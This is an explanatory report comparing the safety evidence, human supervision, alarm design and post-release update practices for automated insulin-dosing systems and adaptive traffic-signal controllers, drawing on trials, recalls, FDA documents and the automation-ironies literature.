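The table's figures are optimistic because they hold only if future use resembles the trial. Everyone in the Control-IQ group used Dexcom's G6 sensor. The August 2025 recall concerned unwanted doses when newer Control-IQ+ software was paired with the G7, and no number of patient-years with the G6 could have revealed that fault. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. Simulating 300 virtual patients for a year with no severe episodes would formally give a bound of 1 per 100 patient-years, but the bound would apply only to people who don't exercise, because the simulation leaves exercise out.

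### Larger and newer insulin studies

More recent evidence has made the average benefit of Control-IQ more certain. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) pools seven randomized trials and finds that the system increased time in range by 11.75 percentage points, with an interval of 9.54 to 13.97. During the day, time below 70 mg/dL fell by only 0.22 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.50 to a rise of 0.06. The software clearly reduces high glucose, but the evidence that it prevents daytime lows is weak.

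*Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* (2025) summarizes a trial in 102 children aged 2 to 6, of whom 68 used Control-IQ and 34 received standard care. There were two episodes of severe hypoglycemia in the Control-IQ group and one in the standard care group, so the rates were the same. One child in the Control-IQ group had ketoacidosis.

Medtronic's SmartGuard was cleared in the US in August 2025 on a different kind of evidence. Innolitics' overview of the clearance describes simulations with Medtronic's own virtual patients and a study of 222 people at 25 US sites, all of whom used the system. Average HbA1c fell from 7.4% to 6.7% in adults and from 7.7% to 7.3% in children. Nobody had ketoacidosis. Because 212 people completed the study, the same rule gives an upper bound on ketoacidosis of about 1.4% of users over a period as long as the study. Without a comparison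 group, the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of taking part.

Records from ordinary use can cover many more patient-years than a trial. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) includes data from 9,451 users, with about 170 times the exposure in the trial's Control-IQ group. But it is limited to people with more than 12 months of data after starting Control-IQ, so anyone who gave up in the third month, perhaps after a frightening night, would be missing. Leaving these people out matters a great deal when counting rare injuries, though little when estimating typical glucose levels.

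Smaller studies sometimes record harms that large databases of glucose readings don't. *Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes* (2026) followed roughly 100 children for six months after they switched from injections. Their time in range rose from 45.6% to 68.8%, and none had severe hypoglycemia. Three had mild to moderate ketoacidosis linked to technical problems, although the paper also reports no adverse events. Three cases in about 50 patient-years is a rate of 6 per 100, with a wide interval of roughly 1 to 18. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether injections would have led to fewer cases. That is plausible, though, because children who switch to a pump usually stop taking long-acting insulin.

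### Crash studies of adaptive signals

For signals, the nearest equivalent is comparing crashes before and after an agency installs adaptive control. A simple comparison is misleading because agencies often choose roads that have just had a few years with unusually many crashes, and crash numbers there would probably have fallen anyway. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

The usual correction is the *empirical Bayes* method, which blends a junction's own record with the number expected at similar junctions:

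expected crashes = *w* × (average for similar junctions) + (1 − *w*) × (crashes recorded here)

Suppose a junction had 12 crashes a year, similar junctions average 8, and the weight *w* is 0.4. The expected number of crashes without any change is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.4. If the junction has 10 crashes in the year after installation, the fall is 17% by the simple comparison but only 4% by the corrected one. The full method also allows for changes in traffic volume.

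Jiaqi Ma, Michael Fontaine and colleagues used this method in 2016 to evaluate adaptive control at 47 urban and suburban junctions in Virginia. They estimated that there were 17% fewer crashes in total than expected, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 27%. They found no statistically significant change in crashes that killed or injured someone. These crashes matter most for safety, but they are rarer, so the estimate is less precise.

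A 2018 study of 41 junctions in Pennsylvania, by Zulqarnain Khattak, Mark Magalotti and Fontaine, covered both Surtrac and the system used in Virginia. There were 13% fewer total crashes than expected, and 36% fewer fatal and injury crashes, a significant reduction. The two studies' results are fairly similar for total crashes but not for severe ones.

Both suggest that conventional adaptive control doesn't make junctions more dangerous on average and may make them safer, perhaps because drivers stop less often. But the cause is uncertain, because agencies that install adaptive control may also replace detectors or correct old yellow-light timings, which could also prevent crashes. The results also don't carry over to learned controllers. In the simulations by Li, Liu and colleagues, controllers trained only to reduce delay caused more collisions than fixed timing.

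### How a better average can hide a worse rare outcome

If a pump fault stopped insulin for five hours once a year, ketones would have time to start building up. Yet even if glucose were out of range for all five hours, the fault would take only about 0.06 percentage points off an 11-point gain in time in range.

In March 2019, researchers in the Control-IQ trial discovered a software error that could wrongly stop insulin for up to several hours, or deliver an unwanted bolus when insulin restarted. As a precaution, they suspended the automation for 33 people for up to four weeks, until an update was ready. Nobody suffered a serious adverse event. Brown and colleagues kept the data from those weeks in their analysis, and the benefit was still consistent over the six months, so someone who saw only the monthly averages would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

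A controller can also improve the average by dosing more aggressively, which lowers all glucose levels, including those that were already low. In simulations of five virtual patients, Banerjee and colleagues found that model predictive control kept glucose in range 81.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for PID. But glucose was below 54 mg/dL for 2.6% of the time with model predictive control and 1% with PID, a difference of 23 minutes a day. Five virtual patients are too few to rank the two methods, but this kind of result is why a trial should report serious lows separately.

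The trade-off is harder to judge when the harms differ in kind. A new controller might cut severe hypoglycemia from 4 to 2 episodes per 100 patient-years, but have a fault that causes one fatal overdose per 10,000 patient-years. Among 100,000 users, it would prevent 2,000 severe episodes a year and cause 10 deaths. Some of the prevented episodes might also have been fatal, so the new controller could still be safer. A trial the size of Brown and colleagues' would have less than a 1% chance of including even one of these overdoses.

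### What a mathematical proof covers

A formal proof covers only the cases in its model, though it seems to avoid the problem of sample size because it covers all of those cases at once. Banerjee and colleagues demonstrated this limit with an insulin controller that had a mathematical safety certificate. If glucose started between 110 and 140 mg/dL and nobody intervened, the controller kept it there. After a meal of 100 grams of carbohydrate and a 2-unit dose, it brought glucose back to 120 mg/dL in about three hours, as the theory predicted.

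The guarantee fails in the earlier example, where the wearer takes an extra bolus after a meal. With glucose above 300 after two hours and a correction factor of 20, ordinary clinical advice gives (300 − 120) ÷ 20 = 9 units. Together with the controller's insulin, this dose leads to hypoglycemia. The proof is still correct, but its assumption that the wearer's doses are random does not hold here.

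Banerjee and colleagues then added a model of the wearer's behavior, learned from data on 20 people, and trained a new controller to stay safe despite those actions. In simulation, glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL. The new certificate holds only with a chosen probability, 95% in their example, and only if the behavior model is right. It may not cover someone whose habits differ from the model's or change on holiday.

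A proof about dosing equations also cannot rule out faults in code it doesn't cover. Tandem's first Control-IQ+ recall came from the way the software filled gaps in sensor data, so a proof that assumed a correct glucose trend would have missed the fault. Broader proofs can cover the code too, but the National Academies note, in a discussion of robots, that the complexity of most problems limits the use of formal control theory to constrain learned controllers.

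### Why learned controllers need more than test results

The National Academies consider machine learning especially hard to fit into this kind of argument. Safety engineers conventionally check software against a specification, but a trained network's only specification is its data and its reward.

Learned systems can also perform very well under test conditions and badly just outside them. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat a human champion. After the organizers changed the track slightly, the human pilots won easily. Tests by Kwesiga and colleagues on unfamiliar traffic patterns suggest that a signal controller could fail in the same way when roadworks close a lane.

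The report contrasts a 5% error rate, which it calls excellent for a standard image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that some critical systems must achieve. It calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is a little unfair, because the first rate is per image and the second is normally per hour of operation, and a controller can often recover from one misread image when the next arrives. But testing alone can't demonstrate such low rates. By the rule used for the Control-IQ trial, a city would need three billion hours without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion per hour. That is about the total time all US traffic signals combined operate in a year.

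Most traffic signals may not need to meet that standard. The National Academies suggest they could fall under the lowest of four safety levels. At that level, the underlying international standard allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Ruling out a higher rate takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which 34 junctions would accumulate in about a year. A city could manage that if the software and conditions stayed much the same throughout.

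The evidence that traffic signals run by a learned controller will never show conflicting greens can come from tests of the conflict monitor, whose 120 channel pairs a technician can check one by one. Tests of the controller itself then only need to cover delay, long waits and queues. No equivalent monitor catches an insulin dose based on a false glucose reading, so more of the evidence that a learned insulin controller is safe has to come from patient-years of use, including those after its release.

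## What can a human supervisor do in time?

Testing misses some faults, so both insulin systems and traffic signals depend partly on people to notice and fix problems. How much they can do depends mostly on how fast the harm develops. A wearer usually has a few hours to replace a failed pump, but green lights for conflicting traffic can cause a crash before an operator has read the alarm.

### Three kinds of supervision

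People can supervise a controller by approving each action, by watching it and stepping in, or by setting limits in advance and reviewing the results. Most systems combine these, with different people responsible for each.

| | Insulin | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The wearer or a parent, for meal doses | A signal engineer, for proposed timing plans |
| Watching and intervening | The wearer, a parent or another carer | A control-room operator, with a maintenance crew on call |
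| Setting limits and reviewing results | A clinician, with the wearer | A signal engineer |

People using a hybrid insulin system still approve some of their doses. Cordero, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop*, analyzed data from 36,303 people using Medtronic's 780G outside a trial. Those over 15 started about five boluses a day themselves, which made up 41% of their insulin, and the software controlled the rest.

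A clinician who reviews the data at an appointment can correct a carbohydrate ratio that has been wrong for weeks but can't do anything about tonight's dose. A parent can respond tonight but may not see all of the pump's data. *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024) reports that people following a Control-IQ user from their own phones could see glucose but not insulin. A parent who sees only that glucose is 90 mg/dL and falling can't tell whether the pump has already stopped delivering insulin.

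### Too many decisions to check

An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take a person 2.4 hours, and a third of the decisions would come during eight hours of sleep. If a city has 500 junctions and the AI makes a decision for each one every five seconds, that is 100 decisions a second, or 8.64 million a day. If each check took 10 seconds, the city would need 1,000 operators on duty at all times.

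More staff wouldn't solve the problem, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so a supervisor can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. In one study she cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

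Supervisors can't simply watch for something odd. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Supervisors therefore have to rely on software that alerts them only when something crosses a limit. These limits have to be set carefully. If one in 10,000 decisions in the 500-junction city triggered an alarm, operators would get 864 alarms a day. At two minutes each, those would take 28.8 hours to check, more than one person could do even without a break. If five of the alarms were real faults, about one in 170 would be worth answering, and operators would soon start dismissing alarms out of habit.

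Software can reduce the number of alarms a supervisor has to handle by grouping those that share a cause, or by delaying an alarm for a few minutes in case the problem clears. But the delay leaves the supervisor less time to respond.

### From fault to recovery

For a person to prevent harm, the system has to detect the fault and notify them, they have to understand the problem and act, and the action has to take effect in time. The table gives rough estimates of how long each step takes in two cases. In one, a sleeping pump wearer's glucose is falling. In the other, a faulty detector reports that a side street is empty while a queue grows there. The notification step lasts until the person is aware of the alarm.

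| Step | Sleeping wearer (minutes) | Remote operator (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5–15, mostly sensor lag | 5–15, several cycles of odd counts |
| Notify | 1–30, including waking up | 1–10, behind other alarms |
| Understand | 1–5 | 5–15 |
| Act | 2–5, to find and eat sugar | 1–5, to switch to a stored plan |
| Take effect | 10–15 | 2–10 |
| Total | 19–70 | 14–55 |

If the operator can't switch plans remotely and a crew needs 30 to 120 minutes to reach the cabinet and fix it, the traffic total becomes 43 to 170 minutes.

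The total determines how early an alarm has to sound:

alarm level = lowest acceptable glucose + rate of fall × response time

If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL per minute and must stay above 54 mg/dL, the alarm has to sound at 73 for someone who takes 19 minutes to respond and at 124 for someone who takes 70. Glucose passes 124 on its way back to a target of 110 after almost any high reading, so an alarm set there would protect the heaviest sleeper but would go off so often that most people would turn it down or off. Automatic suspension of insulin is valuable partly because it works without anyone waking up.

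Banerjee and colleagues point out that the wearer of an insulin pump both monitors the system and is part of what it controls. Low glucose can cause confusion, so the wearer may be least able to understand an alarm when it matters most. A traffic jam doesn't affect the operator's thinking in this way. For an insulin user, a second person in the house may help more than a better display.

Bainbridge says a person can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the process. By that standard, the conflict monitor should handle conflicting green signals, and a person can reasonably be responsible for a growing traffic queue or a pump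 that has stopped.

### When the alarm itself fails

In July 2025, Tandem warned US customers that certain t:slim X2 pumps might have faulty wiring in the speaker. The fault can trigger an error called Malfunction 16, which stops insulin delivery and cuts the pump off from the glucose monitor. Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) reported 700 confirmed adverse events, meaning high blood sugar, a need for medical intervention, or both. These led to 59 reported injuries and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

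A single wiring fault could therefore stop insulin delivery, cut off the pump's glucose readings and damage the speaker that sounds the alarm. Neither notice says how many people, if any, failed to hear an alarm. But Tandem planned a software update that would detect speaker failures earlier and add persistent vibration alerts, which suggests the company didn't want to rely on sound alone.

In the meantime, users were to turn on notifications in Tandem's phone app, and those with Dexcom sensors were to use Dexcom's app as a second source of glucose alarms. Tandem's app can report the malfunction when it happens, as long as the pump can still reach the phone. Dexcom's app receives readings without the pump, so it would still work if the pump stopped communicating entirely, but it can't warn anyone until glucose has started to rise. Both apps need a charged, unmuted phone.

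Bainbridge asked in 1983 who notices when the alarm system isn't working, and suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary. In a traffic control room, a broken alarm link looks the same as a night with no faults. A simple remedy is for every cabinet to send a short message each minute, so that the central computer can raise an alarm when the messages stop.

### What alarms cost the people who answer them

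Alarms can wear people out even when they work. In *Perceptions of Emerging Adults With Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, a pump user describes waking about five times in one night. The alerts included one that her glucose was falling and the pump would stop, one that her glucose was rising, and one that the pump would adjust her background insulin. At least two of these were about actions the pump would take by itself.

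Some people sleep through alarms. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* reports that night alarms may disturb a partner more than the wearer, who often stays asleep. A 14-year-old interviewed for *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system* had slept through the first alarm several times and woken when it got louder. Escalating alarms therefore help, but each minute before the louder sound delays the response.

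Parents lose sleep too. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of alarm fatigue in children with diabetes, cites a survey in which about 70% of parents and caregivers of children with glucose monitors rated their sleep as fairly bad or very bad. Alarms were not the only cause, since many parents also wake to check glucose or give insulin. In the interviews with adolescents' families, parents whose children used a closed loop said their sleep was rarely disrupted. People who volunteer for closed-loop research may be unusually comfortable with the technology, but steadier glucose at night plausibly means fewer alarms.

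Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid closed loop, which the FDA approved in 2016, required too much attention from its users. They had to do regular finger-prick tests to calibrate its sensor, and the system often left its automated setting, Auto Mode, and returned control to them.

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 users aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using the system's Auto Mode by three months and 33% by a year. Of the 26 people who had stopped, 16 gave sensor problems as a reason and three mentioned fear of hypoglycemia. Many therefore seem to have tired of looking after the system, while fewer feared what it would do.

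Young people's use of Auto Mode also declined. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, time in Auto Mode among 71 children fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

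Later systems spend much more of their time in automation. Kadiyala and colleagues put the share at 63% to 90% for the 670G in everyday use, and at 90% to 99% for newer systems, including the 780G and Control-IQ. In a trial of the 670G's successor reported by The Hospitalist, automation ended 1.3 times a week for participants. They ended it themselves in 29% of cases, and the device ended it in the rest, most often because the sensor wasn't working.

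Cordero and colleagues found an average of only 0.1 exits a day with the 780G and a newer sensor. Several of them worked for Medtronic, and their everyday-use data came from people who uploaded at least ten days of readings, so people who gave up quickly may be missing. Even at 0.1 a day, a wearer would have about 36 exits a year. If a third happened during sleep, the wearer or a parent would have to deal with about 12 a year at night.

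Fewer interruptions also mean fewer chances to notice that the sensor is wrong. In the study's clinical group, adults went from about four finger-prick tests a day with the older sensor to 0.8 with the newer one, which doesn't need calibration. That is a relief for users, but each test was also an independent check on the sensor.

### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge argues that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and makes the hard parts harder. The operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal. But the automation has been doing the work, so the operator is out of practice.

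"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that operators lose manual control skills they don't use, so a skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own actions.

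The same thing could happen to someone whose pump fails. Suppose their glucose is 250 mg/dL, their target is 110 and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. They inject 3.5 units with a pen. An hour later glucose has dropped only to 230, so they inject another 3. Together the doses can lower glucose by 260, more than the 250 they started with. They forgot to subtract the insulin still working from the first dose, called insulin on board, which the pump used to do for them.

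People who take over also lack a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. A parent woken at 3 a.m. or a traffic operator who opens the page for one junction out of 500 doesn't have that time.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as with the small leaks in Omnipod Pods. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. She recommends that the automation watch for unusual changes as well as correct them. For example, a pump could alert its wearer that it has pumped 40% more insulin than usual since the last Pod change.

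Much of the evidence comes from factories and aircraft. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automation. Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, uses later accidents to argue that the problems Bainbridge described persist. Accidents are a skewed sample, though, because investigators don't examine flights on which a pilot took over and landed normally.

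A traffic control room is fairly similar to these workplaces. An insulin pump user's situation is less obviously similar, because they live with the process all day and can often feel when something is wrong. But they have far less formal training than a pilot and can't watch the pump while they sleep.

### How far practice and better displays help

Bainbridge herself recommended good displays, training and manual practice, the measures usually cited in reply to her as ways to keep people capable. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that isn't practical. Displays can show target values next to actual ones to make drift easier to see. But she cautioned that operators won't watch a display if the computer almost never fails, and that nobody can simulate unforeseen faults. Training for such faults has to teach general strategies.

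*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes specialists for treating human variability as a problem to control. It argues that few of their solutions would work if people couldn't adapt. The diabetes evidence offers some support for this. For example, a parent who puts a spare phone by the bed after a missed alarm is making up for a gap in the system's design.

Practice probably helps people much more with taking over than with noticing a fault. They can rehearse switching to an insulin pen, or putting a junction on its stored signal plan, until they can do it half awake, but rehearsal won't keep them attentive to an unchanging screen for eight hours. It therefore makes sense to have machines detect faults, with a second machine checking the first, and to use the training time to practise taking over.

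Hybrid insulin systems provide some practice, because users count carbohydrates several times a day. A fully closed loop would remove that practice, so someone whose system failed after two years might have to estimate a meal dose for the first time since they began using it. A reduction in daily work like the one reported for Traffic-R1 also leaves traffic operators with less practice, unless the agency uses some of the saved time for drills. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

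### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor first has to know whether automation is on. When it is off, someone who falls asleep believing the pump will adjust their insulin overnight is at more risk than someone who knows it won't. The display should make the current mode easy to see and give a reason for every change of mode, such as "sensor signal lost".

Alarms also need to show what the system has already done. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* notes that people may eat carbohydrate when a low is predicted, even though the pump has already suspended insulin, and end up with high glucose. An alarm reading "insulin stopped 10 minutes ago, glucose 85 and falling slowly" would help the wearer decide whether to eat. For a traffic operator, "0 vehicles detected on the side street in 30 minutes, normally 40" is more useful than "detector fault".

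The manual method has to work without the part that failed. The FDA told people with the affected Tandem pumps to have a backup way of delivering insulin. They need a pen or syringes, unexpired insulin, a blood glucose meter and a written copy of the doses agreed with their doctor, since the usual settings may be on a pump that no longer works. A traffic agency needs stored timing plans that suit current traffic, spare detectors and load switches, and a way to reach the cabinet when the network is down.

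A person who notices a fault also needs the authority to act. If an operator needs a manager's permission to take a junction off adaptive control, the manager's response time adds to the delay. A babysitter who hears a pump alarm but isn't allowed to touch the pump can only phone someone.

Finally, a human can step in only if someone is available. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, a trial with 111 children aged 7 to 13, required families to have an adult with the child every night. Adults who live alone have nobody in that role, so results from closely supervised trials may not fully apply to them.

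Traffic agencies have to staff for bad days, because many faults often happen at once. If a storm disables 40 cabinets and each needs two hours of work, four crews would take 20 hours to repair them all. The last junctions repaired would run on their fallback for most of a day, however quickly the operator noticed the alarms.

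## How are updates and learning kept safe after release?

Unlike a repair, a software update changes how a junction or a pump behaves, and it can reach thousands of devices in one night. Some controllers also change between updates because they adapt to a particular person or road.

### Four ways a controller can change

A *fixed algorithm* keeps the same rules and settings until somebody changes them, though its commands can still vary through the day, as SCOOT's signal timings do. An *adaptive algorithm* adjusts some of its own settings for one user or junction, ideally within limits that engineers have tested. A maker can also retrain a model on new data and release it as a new version. A controller could also learn while in control, so that Thursday's traffic changes how it behaves on Friday without anyone testing the new behaviour.

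| | Insulin | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Medtronic's low-glucose suspension | Vehicle-actuated control, SCOOT |
| Adjusts its own settings | SmartGuard, Diabeloop's DBLG2 | SCATS, which recalibrates its estimate of each lane's maximum flow |
| Trained, then released as a version | Research trials | Field trials such as FuzzyLight |
| Learns new rules while in control | No known product | No known product |

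Medtronic's low-glucose suspension stops insulin for 30 minutes to two hours. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, its design hasn't changed since version 1.0.0.0, which the agency approved with the MiniMed 670G. DBLG2, a phone app from the French company Diabeloop, comes closest to learning while in use. FDA's published summary of the app describes a "self-learning module" that uses the patient's glucose and insulin history to adjust how the app handles meals, corrections and background insulin.

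Limiting how far such a module can change a setting reduces the harm when it adapts to a temporary need. Suppose a person normally needs 0.8 units of insulin an hour, but needs 40% more during a week of flu. A module that fully adopted the new rate would give 0.32 units an hour too much after they recovered. At 40 mg/dL per unit, that would lower their glucose by about 100 mg/dL over an eight-hour night if nothing else compensated. If the module could change the rate by only 10%, the drop would be about 26 mg/dL.

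Trial-and-error learning on a live system is harder to justify because the controller has to try actions with unknown results, which for an insulin pump means giving experimental doses. This kind of learning is more plausible for traffic signals, where the main harm from experimental green times is some delay for drivers, as long as the roadside cabinet still enforces the yellow and crossing times.

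### Changes that FDA authorizes in advance

A US device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency authorize specified changes in advance. FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, and says whether it happens automatically and whether every device gets the same one.
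- The modification protocol sets out the data, any retraining, the tests, the pass marks and the way the update reaches users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

For example, a maker might plan to retrain a network that forecasts glucose without changing the dose limits. The protocol could require tests on records from 500 people whose data was not used in training, and block the release if the new network missed more episodes of low glucose than the old one. The impact assessment might identify the risk that a better average could hide worse forecasts for young children, so the protocol would need a separate pass mark for them.

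At least three insulin controllers have authorized plans, but these are much narrower than that example.

| Controller | FDA authorized the plan | What the maker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ+ | May 2025 | The labeling on compatible insulins, once FDA clears a compatible pump |
| SmartGuard | August 2025, updated January 2026 | Which pumps and sensors work with it |
| DBLG2 | December 2025 | Which pumps and sensors work with it, according to the company |

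The Control-IQ+ entry comes from FDA's clearance letter and summary (2025). For DBLG2, FDA records only that a plan exists, and Indian Pharma Post quotes a Diabeloop co-founder on what the plan covers. None of the plans, as publicly described, lets a maker change how the algorithm calculates a dose. Omnipod 5's December 2025 clearance letter doesn't mention a plan.

SmartGuard's plan is the best documented. A new sensor must first meet minimum specifications. Medtronic then runs trials on virtual patients, connects the sensor to the software and tests the combination. If the results meet criteria that the FDA has already reviewed, Medtronic can add the sensor without another submission. Medtronic follows the same steps for a new pump, except for the virtual trials. When a maker modifies a pump or sensor that SmartGuard already works with, Medtronic evaluates it again and tells users if it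 no longer qualifies.

Adding a sensor can be risky. The unwanted doses in Tandem's August 2025 recall occurred with one particular sensor. Trials on virtual patients could easily miss a fault like that if the simulated sensor delivers cleaner data than a real one does over Bluetooth. Tests of the connected hardware are therefore at least as important as these trials.

### A year from submission to launch

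The latest Omnipod 5 algorithm reached US users almost a year after Insulet submitted it to FDA, and just over half of that time came after clearance. FDA received the submission on June 10, 2025, and cleared it 176 days later, on December 3, according to documents that Innolitics (2025) reproduces. Insulet announced the US launch on June 3, 2026, another 182 days later, and expected to start the international rollout later that year, Fierce Biotech reports. Makers need time to update apps, build stock and train staff. Insulet also announced US compatibility with Abbott's Libre 3 Plus sensor on the same day as the launch, which may have affected the date.

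During the FDA's share of the wait, people outside the company could question the evidence. Insulet's clinical support for the new 100 mg/dL target was a simulated trial, which compared simulated results at 100 with real-world results at the old minimum of 110 and found that the new target was not unacceptably worse. That finding depends on the simulation's accuracy, so an independent check was worth some delay.

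Reviews can also be much faster. SmartGuard's January 2026 clearance took 58 days, judging by the dates on the letter from FDA (2026). The agency had already approved the same algorithms as part of complete insulin systems, and Medtronic ran no new clinical studies. DBLG2, which was new to the US, took 249 days.

Users who wait a year for a lower glucose target mostly miss a benefit, but a year's wait for the correction of a dangerous fault could injure many people. Suppose a fault causes 200 severe lows a year among 100,000 users. About 196 would occur during a 358-day wait for a fix, compared with about eight during two weeks of testing. Those two weeks can still be worthwhile. If a rushed fix had a 5% chance of containing a worse fault that would cause 200 severe lows before anyone withdrew it, skipping the tests would cause ten severe lows on average, more than the eight it would prevent.

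Makers don't always have to wait for clearance. FDA's guidance on software changes generally doesn't require a new submission when an update only returns a device to its cleared specification. A maker can also tell users the same day to switch off automation, though those users then lose its protection.

### When the road changes but the software doesn't

A traffic controller can become unsafe or ineffective even if its code doesn't change. Suppose each lane lets one car through every two seconds. With two lanes open, a 30-second green clears 30 cars, and with one lane closed for roadworks it clears 15. If 20 cars arrive each cycle, the closure makes the queue grow by five cars each time. A controller that measures the whole queue may lengthen the green, but one that relies on a detector in the closed lane counts no cars there and may shorten it.

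A neural network built to take data from eight lanes has no input for a ninth, so engineers have to redesign and retrain it when a lane is added. The new lane also makes the pedestrian crossing longer. If it adds 12 feet to a 32-foot crossing, a pedestrian walking at 3.5 feet per second needs almost 13 seconds instead of 9. Someone has to change the crossing time stored in the signal cabinet, and probably the all-red interval too, whichever software chooses the greens.

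A moved camera is harder to notice. Engineers mark a detection zone for each lane on the camera's picture. If wind or a maintenance crew turns the camera by three degrees, a zone 60 meters away shifts by about 3 meters, roughly the width of a lane. The software may then count left-turning cars as going straight. Because the picture is still clear, this may not set off a fault alarm.

Agencies can handle these changes much as they would a new software version. Before roadworks start, an engineer puts the junction on a timing plan made for them. Afterwards, someone redraws the detection zones and checks the software's counts against an hour of counting by hand before turning adaptive control back on. This depends on road crews telling the signal engineers what they moved.

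Software that relies on another company's AI model has a similar weakness, because the supplier can change the model even when the device maker hasn't released an update. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA asks how makers should deal with this. The Innolitics article had earlier proposed running the same test every night to catch unannounced changes.

### Releasing a version and taking it back

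*Version control* means keeping a record of what ran on each device and when. For a learned controller, the record has to include the network's weights and training data as well as the code. It should also include the settings, since an engineer investigating a crash needs to know which crossing time and detection zones were in use that day.

In a *staged release*, a small group gets the update first. Suppose a new fault affects one user in 2,000 each week. If 100,000 people got the update at once, the fault would affect about 50 of them in the first week. If 1,000 people used it for two weeks first, the expected number of cases would be one, and the formula used for the Control-IQ trial gives a 63% chance of at least one. If none occurred, a second stage of 10,000 people for two weeks would almost certainly produce a case, though somebody would still have to recognize it as a fault. The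 early group also needs to include users of every sensor and pump model that the update supports, or a fault that occurs with only one of them won't appear until later.

The maker or agency also needs a fair comparison with the old controller. If a city updates all its signals in July and delay falls, the school holidays may be the reason. It would learn more by updating a random half of a set of similar junctions and comparing the two halves over the same weeks. A pump maker can do the same with users. Letting volunteers go first is easier, but people who install an update on the first day may also watch their glucose more closely than other users.

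*Rollback*, or returning to the previous version, is fairly simple for a signal if the cabinet still holds the old software and settings. It is harder for a pump. The older version needs a correct figure for insulin on board, or it may repeat a dose the newer one gave. Settings that the pump learned under the new version may not suit the old one. Omnipod 5's algorithm is installed both on the Pod and in the phone app, so the versions in those two places have to match. If the update closed a security hole, rollback reopens it.

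### What monitoring can count

The FDA requires insulin controllers to log critical events, including commands and their confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and whether anyone acknowledged them, and lost connections. Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* reproduces the rule. If a child wakes with a glucose of 45 mg/dL, the log can help show whether the controller ordered too much insulin or an alarm went unanswered, but it can't reveal a sensor error because it records the same false readings that the controller used.

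Makers also collect complaints and report serious injuries to FDA. A complaint about high glucose could concern the sensor, the pump or the controller, which may come from three companies, so the rule requires a plan for dividing the investigations. FDA can require a maker to collect data after release to look for rare harms.

Many traffic signal cabinets log each light change and detector event, and the police record crashes, but the two records are difficult to match. If the time in a police report is off by three minutes and the signal cycle lasts 80 seconds, an investigator can't tell from the log which light was green when the crash happened.

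Injury reports alone can't show which of two products is safer. The table uses invented numbers for two pumps over one year.

| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries reported | 200 | 50 |
| Users | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 2 | 5 |
| Share of injuries that people report | 10% | 50% |
| Actual injuries per 1,000 users | 20 | 10 |

Pump A looks worse by number of reports, better once the number of users is known, and worse again after allowing for how many injuries go unreported. In general:

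actual rate = reports ÷ (exposure × share reported)

Makers usually know how many people use a pump but rarely publish that number with the injury count. The share of injuries that gets reported is mostly guesswork, and it can change quickly, as when the count for Omnipod's leaking Pods jumped after the public warning. This also makes it hard to compare reports from before and after an update. Crash counts also need to be read alongside traffic volume. If crashes at a junction rise from 8 to 10 a year while traffic grows by half, the risk per vehicle has fallen.

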